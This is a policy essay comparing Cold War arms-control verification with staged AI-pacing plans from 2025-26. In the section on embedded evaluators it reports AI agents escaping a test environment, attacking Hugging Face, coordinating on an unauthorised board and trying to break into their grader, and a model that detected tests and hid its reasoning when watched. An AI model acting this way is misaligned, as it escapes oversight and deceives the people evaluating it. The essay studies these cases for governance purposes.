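By 1958 fallout from nuclear tests had caused alarm around the world. That summer scientists from East and West met in Geneva to study whether anyone could detect a secret test. They concluded that about 170 land stations, some ships and a right to inspect suspicious sites would be enough to detect explosions down to a few kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, the only countries that had tested nuclear bombs, stopped testing while their diplomats worked on a treaty. Nobody had built the stations, and the moratorium consisted only of separate announcements by each government.

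Over the following year of negotiation, most of what governments learned about detection made a ban harder to check. American underground explosions in October 1958 suggested that the Geneva experts had underestimated how many earthquakes would look like bombs. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a bomb exploded inside a large cavity would shake the ground far less, perhaps 300 times less. An experiment in a Mississippi salt dome later measured a reduction of about 70 times.

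The moratorium nevertheless held for almost three years. Nobody has found evidence that any of the three countries set off a nuclear explosion of military size during it, although Los Alamos scientists secretly ran experiments with yields below a pound of TNT, which American officials decided not to count as tests. Air sampling could reveal explosions in the atmosphere without anyone's permission, but small underground tests could go undetected.

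The end of the testing moratorium had little to do with detection. In December 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb two months later. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so within two days. Dozens of explosions followed that autumn, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons.

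A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers had been getting ready while the talks went on. On 26 July Khrushchev discussed testing and inspections with McCloy, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev had told the weapons scientists earlier that month that tests would resume. The Americans restarted underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet explosion but were not ready for a large series in the atmosphere until the following April. Because the moratorium allowed each side to prepare in secret and leave overnight, it gave an advantage to whichever side left first.

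Negotiators tried again for a complete ban, and by early 1963 they were close to agreeing on the number of on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven, down from about 20. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgments about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept, and notes that the sides also disagreed about inspection procedures.

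The value of four more inspections depended on how many tremors seismologists could not explain. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 tremors in a year are unexplained and five of them are secret tests. Inspectors who visit tremors at random have a 60 per cent chance of reaching at least one test with three visits and a 92 per cent chance with seven. If 200 tremors are unexplained and five are still tests, the chances fall to 7 and 16 per cent. Real inspectors would use other intelligence to choose their sites, but the example shows why better seismology could have made three inspections more valuable than seven had been.

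In the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect with its own equipment. They left out underground tests, the only kind for which they needed inspectors on foreign soil.

The treaty ended most of the fallout, and the three original parties complied with it. Weapons development continued because testing moved underground, where about three-quarters of all nuclear tests in history took place. Some historians see the failure to compromise between three and seven annual inspections as a lost chance for a complete ban. Others doubt that the US Senate would have approved one with any number of inspections Khrushchev could accept.

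The years of negotiation did improve the tools for detecting explosions. From 1959 the American government funded Vela Uniform, a large research programme on detection that also equipped about 120 earthquake stations around the world. This is good evidence that states invest in better checks once they want a limit. But the government funded the research because it hoped for a treaty, not because of the moratorium, and the research continued after the moratorium collapsed.

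### A threshold that waited sixteen years for its inspectors

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to ban underground tests above 150 kilotons, starting in 1976. Each country could easily detect the other's tests above that limit. Estimating a test's size was much harder, because it required knowledge of the ground the seismic waves had passed through.

Seismologists estimate the yield *Y* of an explosion from its magnitude *m* with a formula of the form

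*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*,

in which *b* is about 0.8 and *a* depends on the rocks. At the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, the waves lost less strength on their way than they did beneath Nevada, so that the same bomb registered roughly 0.4 units higher. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.8), or about three. A lawful test of 150 kilotons would then look like an illegal one of about 470.

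The negotiators had anticipated this. They provided for exchanging geological data and conducting calibration explosions of known yield, but only once the treaty was in force. The United States did not ratify it, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said it would not do so without better means of checking. This kept the treaty from taking effect and held up the data that could have settled the dispute.

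Both governments had said in 1976 that they would respect the limit anyway. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and many seismologists thought the accusation came from a poor correction for geology. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with compliance. The episode illustrates the harm of false accusations, which make obedience less attractive in the compliance model.

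The deadlock broke after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In 1986 he let American scientists from a private organisation set up seismic stations near the Kazakh site. In August and September 1988 the two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The American team lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the team could calculate the yield from the speed of the crushing, without distant seismographs. A new protocol in June 1990 gave both sides the right to make such measurements and to inspect, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December.

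The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so inspectors never used the new rights at a Soviet test. By then the unratified threshold had governed Soviet testing for more than 14 years. It probably held because neither side had much to gain from breaking it. Missiles had become accurate enough that neither needed larger warheads, and a warhead designer could learn a good deal from a test below 150 kilotons. The cable method was available years before 1988, so the delay was mostly political. Critics saw the American demand for better checks in the 1980s as a way to avoid talks on a complete ban, and its sincerity is still disputed.

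### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they created no inspectorate. A state that suspected another of violating the ban could ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments knew they could not verify the ban, but accepted it partly because they did not expect to need the weapons. Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, on advice that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary.

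The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official guardians, began a large expansion of its secret programme at about the time the treaty took effect. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a violation, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists disagreed for years about who was right. Western governments learned the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

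Historians offer different reasons for the Soviet cheating. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued that false information planted by American intelligence may have convinced Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its own work. Others give more weight to Soviet scientists, notably the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would transform these weapons. If Garthoff is right, the ban suffered from the mistrust that the compliance model describes, and better inspection of the United States might have given Moscow less reason to cheat. If the others are right, only better inspection of the Soviet Union would have helped.

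Members then tried to add the missing checks. Britain, the United States and Russia agreed in 1992 to visit one another's facilities, but the arrangement failed within a few years because Russia would not open its military laboratories. From 1995 a group of the convention's members negotiated a protocol with declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. According to War on the Rocks, quarrels over export controls also contributed to the protocol's failure, and the convention still has no standing inspectorate.

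The American objection was partly reasonable, since a factory that can make vaccines can usually make weapons. But without a protocol, there was no body to test inspection methods and fix their faults, and states can still verify little more than they could in 1975.

### Inspectors who saw only what a state declared

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was a weaker version of the inspection body Baruch had wanted. It promotes and inspects civilian nuclear work but does not own it. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, the members without nuclear weapons agreed to let the agency check their nuclear material. The members with nuclear weapons, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, had no such obligation. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that the great powers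 have never submitted to monitoring this intrusive.

The phrase "timely detection" comes from these inspections, called *safeguards*. The agency aims to notice the loss of a "significant quantity" of material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, before a state could turn it into a bomb. For plutonium already separated from spent fuel, the target was to detect a loss within one month. Inspectors compared a state's accounts with their own measurements and used seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. They worked mostly at sites the state had declared.

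Iraq joined the treaty and declared its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors visited about twice a year and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi engineers secretly tried to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same site. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to take the highly enriched fuel from its inspected reactors and make a bomb from it before anyone could respond, but the Gulf War interrupted the work. The plan would have exploited the interval between inspections, so better accounting alone would not have been enough.

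Inspectors discovered the programme only because Iraq lost the war. In April 1991 the Security Council gave them much wider powers than they had under the treaty. That June they photographed lorries carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. It remains uncertain how close Iraq was to a bomb. Early estimates were one to three years, but the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the programme from the Iraqi side, found that it was badly managed and further from success than that. She also argued that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 pushed the programme into secrecy, whereas others argue that the bombing delayed it.

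The agency's members then strengthened the system. In 1992 its laboratories found traces in dust samples from North Korea that did not fit the country's declaration, which showed how much inspectors could learn from such samples. In 1997 the members approved the Additional Protocol, under which a state declares its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of certain equipment, and inspectors may visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples. More than 140 states have brought it into force. But it is voluntary, so the states that cause most concern can decline it. North Korea refused the special inspection that its samples had prompted, and announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty.

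Even so, most members have kept to the treaty's limit for more than half a century, including many that could have built a bomb. Alliances partly explain this, because states such as Japan and West Germany relied on American protection. The inspections played a smaller role by letting states that had decided against the bomb reassure their neighbours.

### The cases compared

| Limit | What others could check at the start | How long it held | What came next |
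|---|---|---|---|
| Plans of 1946 to control or ban atomic bombs | Very little inside the Soviet Union | Never began | Soviet test in 1949, then an arms race |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Tests in the air, but not small ones underground | Almost three years | Mass testing in 1961, then the partial ban |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Almost everything it banned | Original parties have kept it | Testing moved underground |
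| 150-kiloton threshold, agreed in 1974 | That a large test had happened, but not its exact size | From 1976, before ratification | Joint experiments, then inspections in 1990 |
| Ban on biological weapons, 1972 | Almost nothing | Broken at once by the Soviet Union | Failed protocol talks in 2001 |
| Ban on new nuclear-armed states, 1970 | Declared sites | Mostly, but not in Iraq or North Korea | Additional Protocol in 1997 |

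States can keep a limit for years without an agreed way to check it, as they did with the moratorium and the 150-kiloton threshold. In both cases, though, intelligence services could see the worst violations unaided. With biological weapons, where they could see almost nothing, one of the leading parties cheated from the beginning. This fits the rule that the strictness of a limit should match the detection available.

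But the limits that held also required states to give up little. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. The cases here fit that finding well: underground tests replaced tests in the air, accurate missiles made very large warheads unnecessary, and nuclear weapons replaced the biological weapons that the United States gave up. The limits may therefore have lasted because states had little to gain by breaking them, with detection playing only a small part. These six cases cannot separate the two explanations, because the limits that were easy to check were often also the ones that required little sacrifice.

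Adopting a limit before it could be verified did not reliably lead to better verification. It helped seismology advance, but states began using the methods for verifying the 150-kiloton threshold on nuclear tests only when Soviet politics changed. Nuclear inspectors gained new powers only after Iraq had deceived them, and states never created an inspectorate for biological weapons. Putting verification first fared no better in 1946, when the United States tied disarmament to a system of control that the Soviet Union did not want to join. The partial test ban of 1963 avoided choosing between the two by leaving out tests that states could not yet verify. This made the ban durable but allowed the arms race to continue.

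The evidence is also thin because most of these limits depended on the same two governments during a single rivalry, so they are not independent trials. Whether they apply to AI is a separate question. Historians also choose cases that left records, so they seldom cover proposals that officials abandoned before talks began. Undiscovered violations make a limit look successful, and the test moratorium's record looks clean because nobody has found evidence of cheating. Without Pasechnik's defection and the Soviet collapse, historians might still be arguing about whether contaminated meat caused the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

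## What do current staged plans for AI propose, step by step?

Staged plans for AI written in 2025 and 2026 usually describe each stage in detail but say much less about how anyone would know that it was finished. By contrast, McCloy and Zorin agreed in 1961 that a new stage of disarmament should begin only after a review had confirmed that every party had carried out the last one. The AI plans also start in different places. Some begin with a treaty or an emergency deal between governments, others with promises by companies, a domestic law or research on tools.

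### Six stages to a treaty

In November 2025 a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its end state is a halt led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the cap in the earlier examples, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models. The team set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and it thinks too high a limit would do enormous damage.

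The plan has six stages. In the first, the two countries' leaders issue a joint declaration that rules out certain uses of AI, including being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems or hospitals. The countries also start tracking chips and funding research on verification. In the second, officials set up secure lines of communication and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports include the location and capacity of the data centres but not model weights or algorithms. Each government also warns the other before a very large training run. The third stage is for negotiating the ban and testing ways to check how chips are used, and the treaty takes effect in the fourth. In the fifth, the world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, such as alignment, misuse and the concentration of power.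 In the sixth, it builds superintelligence.

The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 would fit into the first two stages. No one has to reduce training until the fourth stage, and the plan sets no date or triggering event for moving from one stage to the next. It presents the sequence as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

The omission matters most just before the treaty takes effect. By then the two governments would have tested their verification methods, but the drafters do not say how well those methods must have worked. They may think this unimportant because they believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. On that view, the early stages mainly build political will, and no engineering work has to be finished first.

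Once the treaty is in force, the timetable becomes much more exact. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to sit in a monitored facility. The drafters give each size of cluster a deadline for registration:

| Chips in the cluster (H100 or equivalent) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
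| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines roughly follow the breakout times, except for the largest clusters, which could finish a forbidden run on the first morning. Under the plan, governments would therefore be monitoring every cluster above 1,000 chips before the treaty begins, and would send staff to the major data centres as soon as it does. The timetable also treats each cluster as if it worked alone. If ten hidden clusters of 100 chips could work together without losing efficiency, they would need only 12 days to break the ban, but they would not be expected on a register until day 100.

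After that, a government that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and each country would accept up to 20 inspections a year, about the number the United States first sought in the test-ban talks. But the treaty's governing council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself.

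The drafters concede that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets, and that there is no political will for it yet. Alberto reports that Trump answered even the milder call for pacing with "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi called it a "Cold War playbook". The drafters think such reluctance would fade if leaders came to believe there was a serious risk of extinction. That seems plausible, but little in the early stages would change a leader's mind about the danger. The reports and notifications in those stages would show each government what the other is doing, but not whether it is safe.

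### Superintelligence in 2040

A halt also has to last until researchers solve problems that may take decades, and a common worry is that it will break down first and leave the world where it started. *AI 2040* avoids a halt. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit best known for its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, published the plan in July 2026. It is a detailed story in which the American and Chinese governments act and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

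The group's Plan A rests on a deal between the two governments that both can verify. They would forbid the rapid acceleration that automated AI research could bring, keeping progress near its historical speed. Research at frontier data centres, including training methods and alignment techniques, would be public, while work at data centres that serve customers could stay private. Several companies in several countries would reach similar capabilities, so that no project gained an overwhelming lead. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since the deal began, for instance with remote switches inside the chips.

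This plan uses publication to check compliance. A laboratory that has to publish its methods finds it harder to hide a forbidden project, and safety researchers everywhere can learn from what it publishes. This works only if inspectors can confirm that the private data centres are serving customers, so the plan depends on power and current sensors that engineers have so far tried on single chips and in simulations.

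The switches are meant to lengthen breakout time. A party that left the deal would have only the chips it had at the start, and would need years to build more. But the switches would not stop it from using better algorithms. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every eight months, as in the estimate that Carlsmith cites, the old chips would be 64 times as effective after four years. Slower research would reduce that figure, while compulsory publication would ensure that both sides had the new methods.

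A government would also have to give its rival the power to shut off much of its computing power, and trust the rival not to use it in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, calls the joint regulatory regime the plan's "linchpin" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The rest of the plan depends on both Beijing and Washington joining the regime.

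Plan A is also hard to use quickly. *A short summary of AI 2040*, by a reader who came to admire it, says that few people will finish *AI 2040* because it is a long story without an executive summary. An official who wanted to carry out the plan would still need a list of what to do first. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the story, but a real agreement would need a test of readiness as well as a date.

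### Evaluators inside the companies

Both treaty plans need China from the beginning, while Amodei's plan leaves global cooperation to the last of its three steps. He proposed it when he did because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because of an incident in July 2026, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes. About 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to break into the system that was grading them.

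In Amodei's scheme, the embedded evaluators would come from an outside organisation such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. They would have ongoing access similar to that of employees, and would check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether its models act as people intend. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model, which matters because a company can do a great deal with a model before anyone outside hears of it. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

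The companies have carried out part of the plan. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, and according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), outsiders had evaluated its latest model before release. However, thezvi found that the evaluators still had less access than employees. Musk publicly replied to the plan only with "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to any particular policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes.

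Even with full access, evaluators might learn less than the comparison with banks suggests, because an AI model, unlike a bank's loans, may behave differently when it is being watched. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, safety testers found that OpenAI's model Astra correctly identified that it was in a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Under a voluntary commitment, evaluators can only report what they find, whereas a bank supervisor is backed by a regulator who can order the bank to stop.

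There are also few organisations that both companies and the public would accept as evaluators. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers to METR's "monopoly on trust". If one small organisation evaluates every frontier company, a mistake in its methods affects all of those evaluations, and it may struggle to criticise companies whose cooperation it needs.

Coordination among companies may violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, because a court could treat a promise between rivals to slow down as an agreement to restrict output. Holland & Knight finds that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements, and recommends involving the government. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. He says the steps need not follow a strict order, but the law seems to fix the order of some of them, because companies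 that agreed on a speed limit before Congress or the Justice Department had cleared it could end up in court.

Competition makes such promises fragile. 80,000 Hours points out that a company that holds back for a week risks losing customers, investors and researchers to a rival that does not. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company had such a clause, one company's release of an unsafeguarded system could lead all the others to relax their requirements.

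Amodei outlines a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. In passages thezvi quotes, Amodei adds that states should remain free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. thezvi supports most of this but doubts that the assessments and audits would have much force. He expects a company could write a report that satisfied the law without revealing much, and notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for a Californian law and another for its own use.

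Observer raises a different objection to Amodei, arguing that companies should keep developing models as fast as they like but delay releasing them, as drug companies test a new compound before selling it. This would be cheaper and easier to check, because everyone can see a release. But AI agents, unlike drugs, can escape from the laboratory by themselves before release, and about 95 per cent of the agents that escaped at OpenAI were running an internal research model.

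### Domestic rules in order of difficulty

AI Futures Project published a second plan in August 2026, less than a month after Plan A. It applies only to American companies and consists of rules the US government could adopt one after another, starting with the easiest to enforce. The group believes the government could impose them immediately with very little preparation, though more preparation would make them cheaper and more effective.

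The simplest rule is a temporary pause on training, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers. Auditors could check this more easily than almost any other rule, because they would not have to tell permitted training from forbidden training. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has a rule that lets training resume, and might skip it if dangerous capabilities still seem far off.

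The government could then set minimum shares instead. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, and could choose how to use the rest. A company with 100,000 chips would have at most 5,000 for private work on more capable models. By the earlier arithmetic, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 231 days on those 5,000 chips, compared with less than 12 days on all 100,000.

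Auditors might struggle to judge what counts as safety research, since work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too. The plan avoids this problem by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25 per cent. A company that used it to build a better product would be giving the product's secrets to its competitors. The rule is clever, though Chinese developers could read the results too. The government would also measure how capable the models had become and adjust the shares to match.

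As an alternative to the shares, the government could restrict which models companies use for research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Suppose a company completes new models in January, May and September. In October its researchers could use the January model to help build the next one, but they would have to wait until February to use the May model. This would weaken the loop in which each model speeds up the development of the next, and postpone the point at which an AI system could sabotage research on its successor.

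The group's ideal is a direct limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work would cause an existential catastrophe, and the government might require that chance to stay below 1 per cent a month. A company could then use any methods it could show were safe, and competitors would gain from agreeing on safer but less efficient designs.

The 1 per cent figure is only an example, but it shows how hard such a limit would be to choose. A constant risk of 1 per cent a month adds up to about 11 per cent in a year and 45 per cent in five years. If the limit applied to each company separately, the combined risk from several companies would be higher still. Nobody can measure the monthly risk to within one percentage point. The group admits that risk assessment is subjective, and that this rule would be less robust than the others against a malicious or incompetent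 government.

The adjustable shares also depend on a measurement. In ChinaTalk's discussion, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI research, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing to a pause. If he is right, a government might loosen the shares because models had stopped improving on its tests, even though they were still improving in ways the tests did not cover. Keeping the tests private would make it harder for companies to train models to pass them, but would not solve this problem.

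Most critics of domestic rules worry about China. AI Futures Project and ChinaTalk both expect Chinese developers to slow down too, but AI Futures Project still recommends moving to international rules as early as possible.

### Preparing for a slowdown

Many people who want the option of slowing AI development do not want to use it yet. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from AI employees that more than 1,300 people eventually signed, reflects this position. It calls for the government to back international work on tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not specify what limit the tools would enforce, who would decide to use them, or when.

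Fist and Khan write in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the letter's signatories imply three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and the option to slow it down is a good way to address the danger. The letter does not defend these claims. Its breadth helped it attract support, including from the companies, but it also means two people could sign it with quite different laws in mind.

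The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank where Fist and Khan work, tried to turn the letter into policy. It found some support for the claim about automation but thought its effect on the speed of progress was unclear. Anthropic's measurements showed its recent models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A month later, Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Outsiders cannot easily settle this because much of the relevant evidence stays inside the companies. Those who trust the companies' account have more reason to want a limit soon.

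IFP makes 23 recommendations that it thinks would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out to be harmless. It asks Congress to spend at least $84 million a year on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for testing AI models, and to require companies to report on internal systems as well as public ones. It notes that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack. It also recommends that intelligence agencies look for foreign data centres and that other agencies strengthen defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

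The part on verification is the most relevant to a staged transition. IFP says that by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world may be working on verification technology. It wants a consortium of government and industry to buy test equipment, build a data centre whose work outsiders can verify, and hold a contest. Each team would get a small cluster of chips and join mock agreements on how to use it. The consortium would pay prizes to teams that broke an agreement without being caught, and to teams that proved another had cheated.

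IFP suggests a conditional rule for the limit itself. The testing centre would publish thresholds for dangerous automated research in advance. If a company crossed one, that would only "trigger consideration" of whether the government should encourage it to move staff and chips toward safety work or toward putting existing AI to use. IFP does not think conditions now justify such a shift. AI could still improve much faster under this rule than it does today.

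People who think the danger is near will object that none of IFP's recommendations slows anyone down. IFP replies that without better tools, an international deal would require large-scale inspections or closing data centres, so "pacing" might end up meaning a pause. A harder objection is that IFP wants to prepare verification measures with China in the bilateral dialogue while tightening controls on sales of chips and chip-making machines to China to extend the American lead. Amodei also combines cooperation with export controls. The 1961 principle was that no stage should give one side an advantage, and China already suspects that the calls for a slowdown are meant to give the United States one.

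### A deal made in an emergency

All of these plans assume that governments will have time to prepare. Some people who work on verification expect that no president will act until frightened, and that there will then be only weeks to respond. That is too short for a treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took about three years to negotiate and two more to come into force, so they plan for something closer to the handling of a military crisis.

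The first stage in this plan is two to four weeks of emergency meetings, held after the president decides that superintelligence is too dangerous to leave to the companies. The meetings lead to an interim deal that provides about three months of extra time. American companies sign a charter, and the United States and China place strict requirements on the largest data centres. Development continues at first but is limited before AI systems begin to improve themselves without restraint. Meanwhile, the government spends heavily on verification tools, as it did on vaccines during the pandemic. Those tools allow a durable deal that includes other countries, and superintelligence follows if people want it and researchers know how to build it safely.

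Governments would have to check the interim deal with spies, satellites, inspectors and export records, because in a crisis they will rely on what they already trust. Supporters therefore think specialists should wait until after the interim deal to work on elaborate mechanisms, such as secure meters inside chips and cryptographic proofs of training. They estimate that fewer than 100 people now work seriously on verification and that an emergency could multiply that number by a hundred or more. A year of work by today's specialists on a difficult device may then save only a few days later, while simple inspection rules could be ready when the president asks for them.

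This is right about the first day, but the following three months are much more doubtful. Scher and Thiergart allowed up to two years for one simple device, and Samar Ansari allowed much longer for meters built into chips. More money would shorten those times, but a device also has to survive experts' attempts to defeat it, and factories have to make enough of it. If the work took even one year, the governments would have to renew a three-month deal three times, perhaps with less fear each time. The moratorium on nuclear tests also began before anyone had built the stations that would verify a treaty, and it ended when one side had finished preparing to leave.

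Supporters of the emergency plan have not settled how it would end. Their open questions include which conditions would allow work to resume, who would approve the restart, and how to keep that decision away from people who would profit from resuming or from never resuming.

### The plans side by side

| Plan | First step | First binding limit | Means of checking it | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
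| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders | Ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, in the fourth stage | Chip registers, inspectors on site, intelligence | Superintelligence, after states solve the safety problems |
| Plan A, AI Futures Project | Deal between the United States and China | Ban on rapid acceleration through automated research | Published research, joint regulation | Superintelligence around 2040 |
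| Domestic rules, AI Futures Project | Temporary pause, unless the danger is far off | The pause | Auditors inside companies | Rules that let training resume, then international pacing |
| Three steps, Amodei | Embedded evaluators | Speed limit on self-improvement, if a law requires it | Evaluators and audits | None needed, as development continues |
| 23 recommendations, IFP | Disclosure, testing capacity, research on tools | None yet | Tools still to be built | Research resumes as safeguards improve |
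| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Government support for tools | None | None | None |
| Emergency deal | The president's decision in a crisis | Requirements on the largest data centres | Spies, satellites, inspections, export records | A durable deal, then superintelligence if people want it |

The domestic rules give the clearest condition for moving to the next stage, since the pause would end once the government could administer a rule that permits training. Officials could meet that condition while the models remained as dangerous as before. The draft treaty goes further by letting its technical staff test models trained under the cap and revise the thresholds if the models are too capable, which is a form of validation. It has no comparable test for leaving the stages before the cap.

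For those early stages, IFP's contest could provide some of the missing evidence. If the teams that break the mock agreements were caught six times in ten, for example, negotiators would have a first estimate of the chance of detection, which the compliance model needs to calculate how strict a limit can be. The estimate would be generous, because a state could spend far more on hiding than a contest team and would have more than one small cluster to hide in. But the two governments could agree before the contest on a detection rate that would let them begin negotiating a ban, and on a higher rate that would let them sign it.

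## When is a temporary restriction legitimate if compliance cannot be checked?

Two governments could agree on the detection rate they would require before signing a ban on large training runs. Their agreement would not explain why a company in Texas, a researcher in Hangzhou or the government of Brazil should obey the ban, especially in the years before anyone can tell whether the others are obeying it.

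A rule-making body is *legitimate* when it has a right to make rules that others have reason to respect, even if they would have preferred different ones. A legitimate body can make bad rules. Most people think they should pay a foolish tax passed by their parliament, even while they campaign against it. A body with no right to make rules can also make a good one. If a foreign navy blockaded a country's ports to stop its people from smoking, their health might improve, but they would have no duty to obey the navy.

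Superior knowledge does not give anyone the right to impose a restriction either. The philosopher David Estlund called the belief that it does the "expert/boss fallacy", as Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Joseph Raz gives expertise more weight. For Raz, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. But people must be able to judge the authority's record, and they have little evidence for doing so when a limit is unverified.

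Public support for a restriction does not by itself authorise anyone to impose it. In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, but about four in ten trusted neither party on AI and 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported in December 2025 that eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach, but voters were divided over who should oversee AI, with 28 per cent choosing the industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president.

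Support for slower progress does not imply support for any particular limit or for whoever would impose it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, so a government could not cite a general wish for slower progress as support for a halt. None of these polls surveyed people outside the United States.

### An argument in six steps

Someone who wants to restrict AI before anyone can check compliance might argue as follows:

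1. Advanced AI could cause grave harm that nobody could reverse.
2. If states wait until they can verify a restriction, they will lose the chance to prevent the harm.
3. The restriction is necessary, and its costs are in proportion to the danger.
4. The body that imposes the restriction has the standing to do so.
5. The restriction shares its burdens fairly.
6. Somebody independent can review the restriction and change it.

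Therefore, those under the restriction have reason to obey it for now.

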